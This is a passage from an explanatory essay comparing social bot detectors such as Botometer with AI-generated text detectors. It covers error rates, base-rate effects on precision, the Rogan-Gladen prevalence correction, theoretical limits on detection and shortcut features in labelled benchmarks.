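# What the unreliability of social bot detectors teaches about detecting AI-generated text

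## What bot detectors and AI-text detectors do

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, at least partly, and that passes for a person. For about a decade, researchers looked for these accounts on Twitter with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Most academic counts of Twitter bots relied on one classifier, Botometer, from Indiana University. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, teachers, editors and researchers began to use similar programs on prose. An AI-text detector scores a text for signs that a language model wrote or edited it, without relying on a mark added to the text beforehand. Both kinds of detector return a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the program flags an account or a text.

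### How Botometer worked

Botometer, first called BotOrNot, was trained on accounts already labeled "bot" or "human". *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), the team's tutorial for social scientists, lists fourteen sets of such accounts used for version 4. The bots include 1,087 fake followers from commercial vendors and 698 accounts that declared themselves automated. The humans include 5,918 celebrities. For several other sets, people labeled the accounts after inspecting them one by one.

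To score a new account, the program fetched the account's 200 latest tweets and tweets that mentioned it, then converted these and the user's profile into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Some features were simple, such as the length of the screen name or the age of the account. Others described the rhythm of posting, the network of friends, the use of adjectives or the emotional tone. The program passed the features to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applied a chain of yes-or-no tests to a few of the features and classified the account as a bot or not. The bot score was the fraction of trees that classified the account as a bot, so the score ranged from 0 to 1.

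Version 4 replaced the single forest with one forest for humans and one for each type of bot, because human accounts tend to resemble one another and bots do not. For example, fake followers stand out by how many accounts they follow compared with how many follow them, while traditional spam accounts stand out by the adjectives they use. The forest with the strongest output determined the final score.

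Many users read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the account was a bot. In fact it meant that 70% of the trees had voted that way, which is enough to rank the account above one with a score of 0.3 and no more. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, a handbook chapter from the same group, describe this misreading as very common. From version 3 onwards the website therefore showed scores on a scale from 0 to 5. For users who did want a probability, the team added the "complete automation probability", or CAP. It applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that 15% of all accounts are bots:

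CAP = 0.15 × P(score | bot) ÷ [0.15 × P(score | bot) + 0.85 × P(score | human)]

Here P(score | bot) is how often bots in the training data receive the score, and P(score | human) is how often humans do. If a score is nine times as common among bots as among humans, and half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has a 90% probability of being a bot. Under the 15% assumption, the probability is 61%. The 15% is the upper end of a 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil, the tool's most severe critics, object in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) that this estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer and that the researchers who made it had not checked the results by hand.

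Botometer spread because anyone with a Twitter account could use it for free and researchers could query it in bulk. By early 2022 it handled about 250,000 queries a day. The handbook chapter counts 911 publications on social bots, covering elections, the Brexit referendum, vaccines, climate change and the stock market, with more than 200 from 2020 alone. Not all of those used Botometer, but a Google Scholar search for its two names in May 2022 gave Gallwitz and Kreil 1,720 results. In the typical study they describe, researchers collected the accounts that had tweeted on some topic, scored them all, picked a threshold (often the middle of the scale) and published the share above it as the share of bots. Other researchers used the scores to remove suspected bots before studying human users.

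All this depended on Twitter's data. After Elon Musk bought the company, which he renamed X in 2023, it ended free access for researchers, and many projects stopped. The university's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) has run the successor tool, Botometer X, in "archival mode" since June 2024 (*Botometer X Python API*). The tool returns stored scores from data that the team collected before June 2023. OSoMe (2026) announced Botometer Blue in October, which scores accounts on the network Bluesky from their profiles. It also gives each account a "slop score", an estimate of how closely its recent posts resemble the output of AI-driven bots. The slop score is in effect an AI-text detector, so one website now offers both kinds of program.

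### Two families of AI-text detector

One family of AI-text detectors consists of classifiers trained on labelled text, much as Botometer was trained on labelled accounts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the research behind the slop score, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues took 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram and had language models write a reply at the same point in the same conversation, imitating the same user. This gave 263,594 pairs of human and machine messages. One of their classifiers follows Botometer's method, using a collection of decision trees trained on handmade linguistic features. The others start from an existing language model and adjust its weights until it separates the two classes, so nobody has to specify the features in advance. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram are also trained classifiers.

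Some cues in raw text are crude, such as how often a single word appears. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares human texts with versions edited by language models, and finds "notably" 27 times as often in the edited versions and "consequently" about 21 times as often. None of the paper's 14 measures of style captures these words, but a classifier that takes the whole text as input can use them. However, such a classifier depends on its training examples. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, ties the performance of trained detectors to the quality and representativeness of their training data, which is also where Botometer was weakest.

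Detectors in the other family measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) explains that the usual ways of choosing among them favour the probable ones. As a result, machine text tends to be more predictable to a language model than human text is. The simplest test averages the log-probability of the tokens. An early tool called GLTR showed how high each word ranked among the model's predictions.

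DetectGPT, from 2023, goes a step further. It makes many slightly altered copies of the text and computes

log p(text) − average of log p(altered copies)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to the whole passage. Text from the model itself sits near a local peak, so almost any alteration makes it less probable and the difference is large. Human text has no such regular pattern. The many copies make the method slow, and Fast-DetectGPT replaced them with a cheaper calculation. Binoculars, another widely used test, contrasts the probabilities that two related language models give to the same text. Researchers call these methods zero-shot, meaning that they need no labelled training set. The label is a little generous, since *C-ReD* points out that they typically use labelled data to turn their raw output into probabilities.

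Both families have trouble with short texts, which Trokhymovych and colleagues consider a serious limitation for social media posts. OpenAI withdrew its own AI-text classifier because it was not accurate enough. Watermarking is a third method, in which the developer plants a statistical pattern in the text as the model writes it. *Sem-Detect* (2026) notes that watermarking is therefore of little use when the source model is unknown.

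### The error measures

Suppose that a detector goes through 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive, that is, really bots or really AI texts. At the chosen threshold it produces this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots or AI texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human accounts or texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If a detector checks 100 positives (bots or AI-generated texts) and 900 human items, it might flag 80 of the positives and 45 of the human items. Prevalence is the true share of positives, here 10%. The flagged share is 12.5% (125 of 1,000), and headlines often report it as if it were the prevalence. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of human items that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, here 64% (80 of 125),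 and it falls as positives get rarer even if the detector stays the same. Overall accuracy is 93.5%, which sounds better than it is, because a program that flagged nothing would reach 90%.

Even specialists confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flagged items that are human. The Botometer tutorial describes a threshold above which 10% of accounts are human, and calls this a false-positive rate of 10%. In the table's terms, this means that precision is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of all human accounts that are flagged. If 15% of accounts are bots, as CAP assumes, that rate is at most 2% in the tutorial's example.

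The table describes a single threshold, and a higher one would reduce both the 80 and the 45. To compare detectors without settling on a threshold, researchers use the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen human item. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ROC-AUC does not show how many humans a detector flags at the threshold used in practice.

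### What counts as a bot, and as AI text

The numbers in the table can be calculated only if someone knows which 100 items are positive, but there is no agreed definition of a social bot. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who include two of Botometer's developers, define bots in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* as accounts that are "totally or partially automated". They prefer this definition because automation is a matter of fact, whereas intent and the ability to imitate a human are matters of judgement. Gallwitz and Kreil use the term as most newspaper readers would understand it, for automated accounts that pretend to be people and try to manipulate opinion.

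A looser usage equates bots with spam. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the largest block of "bots" in Botometer's training data in 2019 consisted of spammy or promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, which the original study had called "content polluters" without claiming that they were automated. Other accounts had received the label for joining "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. (Version 4 no longer used the collection from 2009 and 2010.)

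Many accounts are also only partly automated. A politician's staff may post through scheduling software. A single operator may write posts by hand and use a script to publish them from dozens of accounts. Botometer tended to score cases like this around 0.5. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer concede that there is no objective, agreed definition of a social bot and that even experienced researchers cannot easily classify partly automated accounts.

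If Botometer flags the politician, the flag is correct under Cresci and colleagues' definition and a false positive under Gallwitz and Kreil's. Cresci and colleagues conclude that critics should test a detector against its own definition or make clear that they are using a different one. This principle is fair but hard to apply to Botometer. As the tutorial acknowledges, the tool's training sets came from people with different standards, so it never had a single definition to test it against.

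The term "AI-generated" is no clearer. It can refer to a text that a model wrote from a one-line prompt, a person's draft that a model rewrote, or an essay in which a model only corrected the grammar. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) find five notions in the research literature and add two of their own in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*. Some notions label whole documents and others label single sentences. Some depend on what the writer asked the model to do. Labelling a whole document also requires a cut-off for the share of AI words at which it counts as AI text, and researchers often don't state one. Two benchmarks label every document "AI", including some that contain no AI words.

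Dycke and colleagues had 99 participants write texts in an editor with a built-in language model and logged every insertion, deletion and prompt. On average, the texts were half human-written and half machine-written, with 23 switches between the two. The researchers then ran detectors on the texts and scored the same output under different rules for what counted as AI. When every sentence that came mostly from the model counted, GPTZero had a false-positive rate of 18% and Pangram one of 34%. When sentences that the model had only polished were allowed, the rates rose to 54% and 60%. These rates are a poor guide to how often the detectors flag purely human writing, because most of the texts were co-written and the researchers counted GPTZero's abstentions on uncertain sentences as errors. The more lenient rule also counts a correctly detected AI sentence as a false positive if the writer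 had only asked for polish.

Some newer detectors measure the degree of AI involvement instead of giving a yes-or-no label. EditLens, a trained model, scores the extent of AI editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, up to 0.63 as edited, and above that as AI-generated. *MixDetect* (2026) works word by word and measures the scope of the editing (how much of the text it touches) separately from its intensity (how heavily), then multiplies the two. An essay lightly polished throughout (scope 1, intensity 0.2) therefore gets the same total as an essay in which a model wrote one paragraph making up a fifth of the text (scope 0.2, intensity 1), though few teachers would treat the two alike.

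### Counting a population and judging one case

Researchers who estimate how many newspaper articles contain AI text need an accurate total, while a university examining a student's essay needs a correct judgment of that essay. The table shows how differently the same detector can perform in these two roles. It gets 65 items wrong, flagging 45 humans and missing 20 positives, but the errors largely offset each other, so the flagged share of 12.5% is fairly close to the true 10%. The errors could stop offsetting each other with a different mix of humans and positives, but a researcher who knows the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate for that population can correct the total. This correction doesn't help the 45 people wrongly flagged. They make up 36% of everyone flagged, and the score doesn't show which people they are.

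Botometer's developers wrote their advice mainly for people studying groups of accounts. Yang, Varol and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of scores between two groups instead of choosing an arbitrary threshold. If a threshold is unavoidable, they recommend repeating the analysis with several. Someone who has to judge a single account or essay cannot do either. OSoMe describes its scores, including the new ones for Bluesky, as signals of automation and not as a definitive classification.

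The two uses also differ in where the definition of AI text comes from. Researchers surveying newspapers can define it however they like, provided they state their definition and apply it consistently. In an accusation, the definition comes from the rule the writer allegedly broke. If a university allows students to polish their English with a language model, a detector can correctly detect that a student used a model without giving any reason to punish the student.

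## The arithmetic of rare cases, thresholds and counts

How much a flag is worth depends on how common bots or AI texts are among the items that someone checks. Write π for the prevalence, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Out of all items, the detector correctly flags a share π × s and wrongly flags a share (1 − π) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

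precision = π × s ÷ [π × s + (1 − π) × f]

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, give realistic values for Botometer. Using accounts they knew to be bots or humans, they calculated that if 15% of Twitter accounts were bots, a threshold of 0.76 would give a sensitivity of 0.20 and a precision of 59%. Correctly flagged bots would then make up 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of all accounts. Since these would be 59% of all flagged accounts, wrongly flagged humans would make up another 2.1% of all accounts, or about 2.45% of the humans, which is the false-positive rate.

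The next table keeps those two error rates fixed and changes only the share of bots among 10,000 accounts.

| True share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 123 | 89% |
| 15% | 300 | 208 | 59% |
| 5% | 100 | 233 | 30% |
| 1% | 20 | 243 | 8% |

The ratio s ÷ f gives the same results more quickly. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by this ratio, which is about 8 here. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 8 to 99, so the account is still probably human. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the bots alongside German members of parliament as the human accounts, sensitivity fell to 0.10 and precision to 24%. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5.6% and a ratio of only 1.8, so a flag in that test was very weak evidence that an account was a bot.

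The ROC-AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on prevalence. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's combined data, it was 0.85 both before and after they adjusted the share of bots to 15%.

### What a one-in-10,000 error rate means

Text detectors now have far lower false-positive rates than Botometer had. Pangram's own figure was for some time about 1 in 10,000 (Emi, 2025, *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*). The blogger veryfineprint, who runs a small romance book community, took this to mean that a flagged passage has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written (*Scanning for Pangram errors*). This is the same confusion as in the Botometer tutorial, and the size of the error depends on what share of the checked passages are AI-generated.

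Suppose the detector catches 98% of AI texts and checks 100,000 texts. If half are AI texts, it flags 49,000 of them and 5 human ones, so about 1 flagged text in 9,800 is human and the blogger's reading is nearly right. If 1% are AI texts, it flags 980 of them and about 10 human ones, so about 1 flagged text in 100 is human. If 0.1% are AI texts, it flags 98 of them and about 10 human ones, or about 1 in 11. These are still good odds by Botometer's standards, but a romance publisher who receives few AI manuscripts is much more likely to accuse an author wrongly than a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 suggests.

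The false-positive rate also varies with the kind of text. Emi lists 0.004% for academic essays and 0.23% for recipes. If 1% of the recipes on a website were AI-generated, almost a fifth of the flagged recipes would be human work. The company's figures have since improved. In *Pangram 4 review*, Kharisma (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, about 1 in 24,000, for the July 2026 version on long English texts in complete sentences. With that rate and the new version's sensitivity of 99.7%, about 1 flagged text in 250 would be human work if 1% of the texts were AI-generated.

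Checking an author's work repeatedly raises the risk of a false flag. If someone cuts a human-written novel of 90,000 words into 300 passages and checks each one, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per passage gives a 3% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Emi makes a related calculation for a university that receives 100,000 papers a year. If students had written all of them, Turnitin's published false positive rate of 0.51% would produce about 500 false accusations, and Pangram's rate for essays would produce 4.

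Many detectors display a percentage instead of a flag. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" next to an essay. The number might be a probability, the share of sentences that resemble AI text, a percentile, or a raw score rescaled to run from 0 to 100. It can be the probability that a model wrote the essay only if it includes an assumed prevalence of AI text, as Botometer's CAP does for bots. A company that calibrates its scores on equal numbers of human and AI texts has assumed a prevalence of 50%, but the instructor may have good reason to think the true figure is 5%.

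### The circularity argument

A researcher who counts bots faces the same missing number in a more awkward form, because the share of bots is what the count is supposed to find out. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that the usual method is therefore circular. Their argument starts from the rule that a classifier must follow to make as few mistakes as possible. Let x stand for everything the program has measured about an account and p for the share of bots in the population. The rule is to call the account a bot if

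p × P(x | bot) > (1 − p) × P(x | human)

which is the same as requiring that

P(x | bot) ÷ P(x | human) > (1 − p) ÷ p

The left side measures how much more typical the account is of bots than of humans. The right side is the threshold it must exceed, which depends on p. If half of all accounts are bots, the account only has to be more typical of bots than of humans. If 15% are, it has to be 5.7 times as typical of bots as of humans, and if 1% are, 99 times.

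Conversely, anyone who sets a threshold has chosen a value of p, the assumed share of bots, knowingly or not. A researcher who thinks that bots are everywhere picks a lower threshold than a sceptic does, and so finds more of them. Even a threshold in the middle of the scale implies a value of p. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that Botometer's ordinary score corresponded to an assumption of roughly 50% bots, well above the CAP's 15%. When they scored about 522,000 followers of German political parties in 2019, 67% came out above the middle of the scale, and 51.8% above the stricter threshold of 0.76.

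They add that the circle may begin before any program runs. People who label training accounts by hand also have expectations about how common bots are, partly from news reports about earlier Botometer studies. If they expect too many, they label humans as bots, and the program learns from these labels.

A simplified case shows how much the assumed share of bots can affect the result. Suppose that human accounts' scores follow a bell curve and that bots' scores follow an equally wide curve centred 1.5 standard deviations higher. The ROC-AUC is then 0.86, about what Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured for Botometer. Each row below applies the rule above with a different assumed share of bots, and the last three columns give the share of accounts flagged for three true shares of bots.

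| Assumed share | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Flagged if truth is 0% | Flagged if truth is 5% | Flagged if truth is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 22.7% | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| 15% | 2.8% | 34.2% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 11.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

If 5% of accounts are bots, the share counted as bots can range from 0.9% to 25.4%, depending on the assumption. Under the 50% assumption, 22.7% of accounts would be counted as bots even in a population with none. Gallwitz and Kreil are right that a raw count of this kind mostly reflects the threshold.

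However, a researcher who correctly assumes that 5% of accounts are bots gets an estimate of 0.9%, because the rule is designed to minimise wrong decisions about individual accounts, not to produce an accurate total. When bots are rare and hard to tell apart from humans, it minimises these errors by flagging very few accounts and missing most of the bots.

Within each row, though, the flagged share rises steadily with the true share, so anyone who knows that row's two error rates can calculate the true share from the flagged share.

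### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have had a formula for this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in two steps. The flagged share F consists of correct and false flags:

F = π × s + (1 − π) × f

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (F − f) ÷ (s − f)

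The formula does not require an assumed share of bots. In the simplified case, it gives 5%, apart from rounding, for each of the three flagged shares (25.4%, 4.4% and 0.9%) when the researcher uses the error rates from the same row. The threshold can therefore be arbitrary, as long as researchers measure both error rates at that threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that tools like Botometer offer little hope of *any* value for estimating prevalence unless the scores of bots and humans hardly overlap. This goes too far as a claim about theory, because overlap makes the estimate less precise but not circular. But it is a fair description of the studies they criticise, which published the flagged share without correcting it.

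The correction is only as good as the error rates. Suppose that a detector flags 10% of a collection of web pages:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 10.1% |
| 4.5% | 0.725 | 8.1% |
| 9% | 0.725 | 1.6% |

In the first row, the false flags and the missed AI texts almost cancel out, so the raw 10% happens to be right. In the last row, nearly all the flags are false. The raw 10% alone is not enough to tell which row applies.

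Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. The rates must hold for the population under study, but published rates often come from a different one. In a well-known Botometer study, Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign, also at a threshold of 0.76. Correcting this figure with the error rates that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's combined data imply gives about 42%, while the rates from their German politicians give nearly 100%. Gallwitz and Kreil later scored the followers of the same parties, inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots.

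The problem is the borrowed error rates, not the formula. The followers included many people who had hardly ever tweeted, and Botometer tended to flag such accounts, so its false-positive rate was probably far higher among followers than among members of parliament. The program had also changed between 2017 and the 2019 test. Correcting a count with error rates measured elsewhere can make it less accurate.

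Comparing two groups does not remove the difficulty, although it can look like a way out. If both error rates are the same in both groups, the formula implies that

difference in flagged shares = (s − f) × difference in prevalence

so the direction of the difference is right and only its size is too small. With the error rates from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's combined data, a true gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 1.8. But if the detector makes more false accusations in one group, a gap appears where there is none. This is a weakness in the advice of Botometer's developers to compare the score distributions of two groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend against it, because data sets with the same share of bots produced differently shaped distributions. Edwards and colleagues' remedy is to measure the error rates separately in each group.

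### When the flagged share is close to the false-positive rate

The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share. When the two are nearly equal, this leaves a small difference between two uncertain numbers. In the table for a flagged share of 10%, if the false-positive rate in the first row is really 2% instead of 1%, the estimate drops from 10.1% to 9.1%. If the rate in the last row is really 8% instead of 9%, the estimate nearly doubles, from 1.6% to 3.1%. At a false-positive rate of 10% the estimate would be zero, and above that it would be negative. Prevalence can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a useful sign that the false-positive rate does not fit the population.

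The formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) makes the sources of uncertainty explicit. If the researcher scores n items, and measured the sensitivity on m known positives and the false-positive rate on r known negatives, then

variance = [F(1 − F) ÷ n + s(1 − s)π² ÷ m + f(1 − f)(1 − π)² ÷ r] ÷ (s − f)²

The third term matters most when positives are rare, because (1 − π)² is then close to 1 and π² close to 0. Edwards and colleagues work through a small survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The error rates came from a validation study with 221 infected women but only 32 uninfected ones, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence of zero. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women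 in the validation study, so testing more people in the main survey would hardly have reduced it.

Bot detectors and AI-text detectors have the same problem. If the 9% false-positive rate in the last row is estimated from 200 human texts, the uncertainty in that rate alone gives the corrected 1.6% a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 human texts, the standard error falls to less than half a point.

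A coronavirus study from the spring of 2020 shows what happens when researchers neglect this. A team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the team reported a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%, or 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, noted that the test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples without antibodies. That suggests a false positive rate of 0.5%, but so few errors are also compatible with a rate of 1.5%, at which all 50 positive results could be false. When Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates vary within what the validation data allowed, the 95% interval for the prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%.

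The team then added more validation studies, 13 of them on false positives, and pooled the results. Gelman and Carpenter objected that the studies' results varied by more than chance would explain, so the error rate evidently differed between settings. Once they allowed for such differences, the interval depended on how much variation they considered plausible, running from 0 to 16% under loose assumptions and from 0.1% to 2.1% under stricter ones. The upper limit reached 16% because only three studies had measured the sensitivity.

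Pangram's rates for essays and recipes also differ from one setting to another, by a factor of more than 50. But at rates this low, the effect on counts is small. If 1% of a collection is AI text, a detector with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% flags 0.99%. Botometer, with the error rates from the first table, would have flagged 2.6% of a population with 1% bots, and most of those flags would have been wrong. A very low false-positive rate makes the raw count nearly usable without correction, if the rate holds for the texts being counted.

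### The limit on separating human from AI text

Theory also bears on whether such low error rates can last. Human writing and AI writing can each be treated as a probability distribution over all possible texts. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

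The texts that a detector flags form one such set. An AI text falls into it with probability s and a human text with probability f, so for any detector

s − f ≤ TV

A detector that catches 90% of AI texts with a false-positive rate of 1% is therefore possible only if the distance is at least 0.89. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, add up this limit over all false-positive rates and obtain a ceiling for the ranking score:

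ROC-AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5, the best possible ROC-AUC is 0.875. It falls to 0.68 at a distance of 0.2 and to about 0.6 at 0.1, which is not much better than guessing. Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate: if human and AI texts are equally common, even the best possible detector is wrong in at least (1 − TV) ÷ 2 of all cases, so better training can only bring a real detector closer to that rate.

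The mathematics is uncontroversial, but the pessimistic conclusion that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that more advanced language models come closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues state this assumption openly and support it with two experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned to imitate artificial sequences of three tokens, and the larger of these networks came closer to the original. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with text from the web. Because nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. On this measure, larger models came closer to the web text.

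This is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Sorting thousands of tokens into five groups can hide differences between human and AI text but cannot create them. GPT-2 also only continued text in the style of its training data. Developers train chatbots further to answer in a style that users like, and this may well move their prose away from what people typically write.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answer the pessimistic reading from a different side. The bound applies to whatever the detector examines, and it may examine more than one text. If n texts come independently from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, however small it was for a single text. They also show how many samples a good detector needs. If δ is the distance for one sample and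 ε the desired ROC-AUC, the number grows in proportion to

(1 ÷ δ²) × log(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

so halving the distance quadruples the number of samples. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier that used only word counts reached a ROC-AUC of 73% on single texts and 97% on pairs from the same source.

*On the Possibilities* and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* are consistent with each other, because both use the same formula for the ceiling and extra samples only increase the distance that goes into it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents them together. A detector may have hundreds of posts to examine from a Twitter account suspected of being a bot, which is Chakraborty and colleagues' example, but it has only one sample from a student accused over a single essay.

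A longer essay contains more evidence, but its sentences are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, though more samples are then needed. Schnell adds that a longer text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that its errors are not guaranteed to shrink to zero without further assumptions about how human and AI writing differ. The samples must also come from the same source, which is not the case for an account on which a person and a script both post, or for an essay that a student and a model wrote in turns.

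Schnell's main objection to the two-process picture is that there is no single human process. A schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce different distributions of text, and so do different models, prompts and rounds of editing. A general-purpose detector has to separate every plausible human distribution from every plausible AI one, so the hardest pair matters more than the average. Excellent results on one pair are weak evidence about untested pairs. Schnell also notes that certainty that a particular essay is AI-generated would require its probability under human authorship to be exactly zero, which is hard to defend for ordinary prose.

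None of this shows that current detectors fail. In fact, the bound can put a number on how well they have done, because a high score is possible only if the distance is large. Rearranged, it reads

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − ROC-AUC))

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), reports a test in which Pangram's ROC-AUC never fell below 99.8%, according to *Digital inkpot*, an account from the university's Booth business school. The distance between the human and AI texts in that test must therefore have been at least about 0.94. GPTZero's 96% on short passages implies a distance of at least 0.72. Botometer's 0.85 implies at least 0.45, although a better program might have separated the same accounts more cleanly. These figures apply to the texts and accounts tested. Rewording a model's draft to avoid detection creates a new distribution,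 which may lie much closer to human prose.

A detector could still have some uses if the distance were small. At a distance of 0.1, the inequality s ≤ f + TV still allows a detector that catches a tenth of AI texts and never flags a human one, if some AI texts contain features that no person would produce. A detector could also still help estimate the prevalence of AI text. The distance limits s − f, which is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, and with s − f at 0.1, a survey of 100,000 texts could in principle estimate the prevalence with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. But dividing by 0.1 also magnifies every other error tenfold. An error of half a point in the false-positive rate would shift the estimate by up to five points, and surveying more texts would not reduce that shift.

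## High scores on labelled benchmarks and what happens outside them

Scores such as Pangram's 99.8% come from labelled benchmarks, which are collections of accounts or texts that someone has sorted into human and non-human. Researchers usually train a detector on one part of the collection and test it on the rest. The best models for detecting Twitter bots reached accuracies of 98% or more on several popular benchmarks, which made the problem look almost solved.

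### One yes-or-no question

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested whether these scores reflected good models or easy benchmarks. They gathered eleven datasets and found 58 papers that had used at least one of them. On each dataset they compared the best published model with a small decision tree, which sorts accounts using at most four yes-or-no questions per account. If the published model had used only profile data, so did the tree. The last column of the table shows how a larger model did on each dataset after training on the others.

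| Dataset | Levels in the tree | Tree's accuracy | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
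| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | none found | 0.56 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | not tested |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The tree came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy on seven of the ten datasets that had a published figure. Accuracy overstates its performance on yang-2013, where humans outnumber bots ten to one and the tree missed many of the bots, but in most cases the simple rule was nearly as good as the best published result.

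The clearest example is cresci-2017, which combines 3,474 human accounts with 10,894 fake followers and spam accounts. Checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98% of them correctly. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted about an earthquake and asked them for details. Anyone who answered was evidently a person, so the labels were sound, but the humans were not the random sample that other researchers took them for. A neural network could score almost 100% on this dataset by learning which accounts tweet about earthquakes.

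Other datasets had similar giveaways. For caverlee-2011, researchers ran honeypots, fake accounts that attract spammers, for about eight months from December 2009. Few of the bots they caught were more than a month old when the project began, probably because Twitter suspended spammers quickly, so an account's creation date was a strong clue. In twibot-2020, the best single clue was whether Twitter had verified the account. The collectors had started from well-known verified users and worked outwards through the network. They had also automatically labelled every verified account as human, but discarded other accounts if the hired labellers disagreed too much.

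The tree did worst on rtbust-2019, a dataset whose creators had identified bots by their suspicious retweet timing. Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data, and they suspect a simple rule would have done much better with it.

### Leaving one dataset out

Simple rules would be no cause for concern if bots really were easy to recognise, but in that case what a model learned on some datasets should also work on others. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests, the type of model behind Botometer, on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. Because the share of bots varies so much between datasets, they reported the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the sensitivity and the share of humans correctly left unflagged:

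balanced accuracy = (s + 1 − f) ÷ 2

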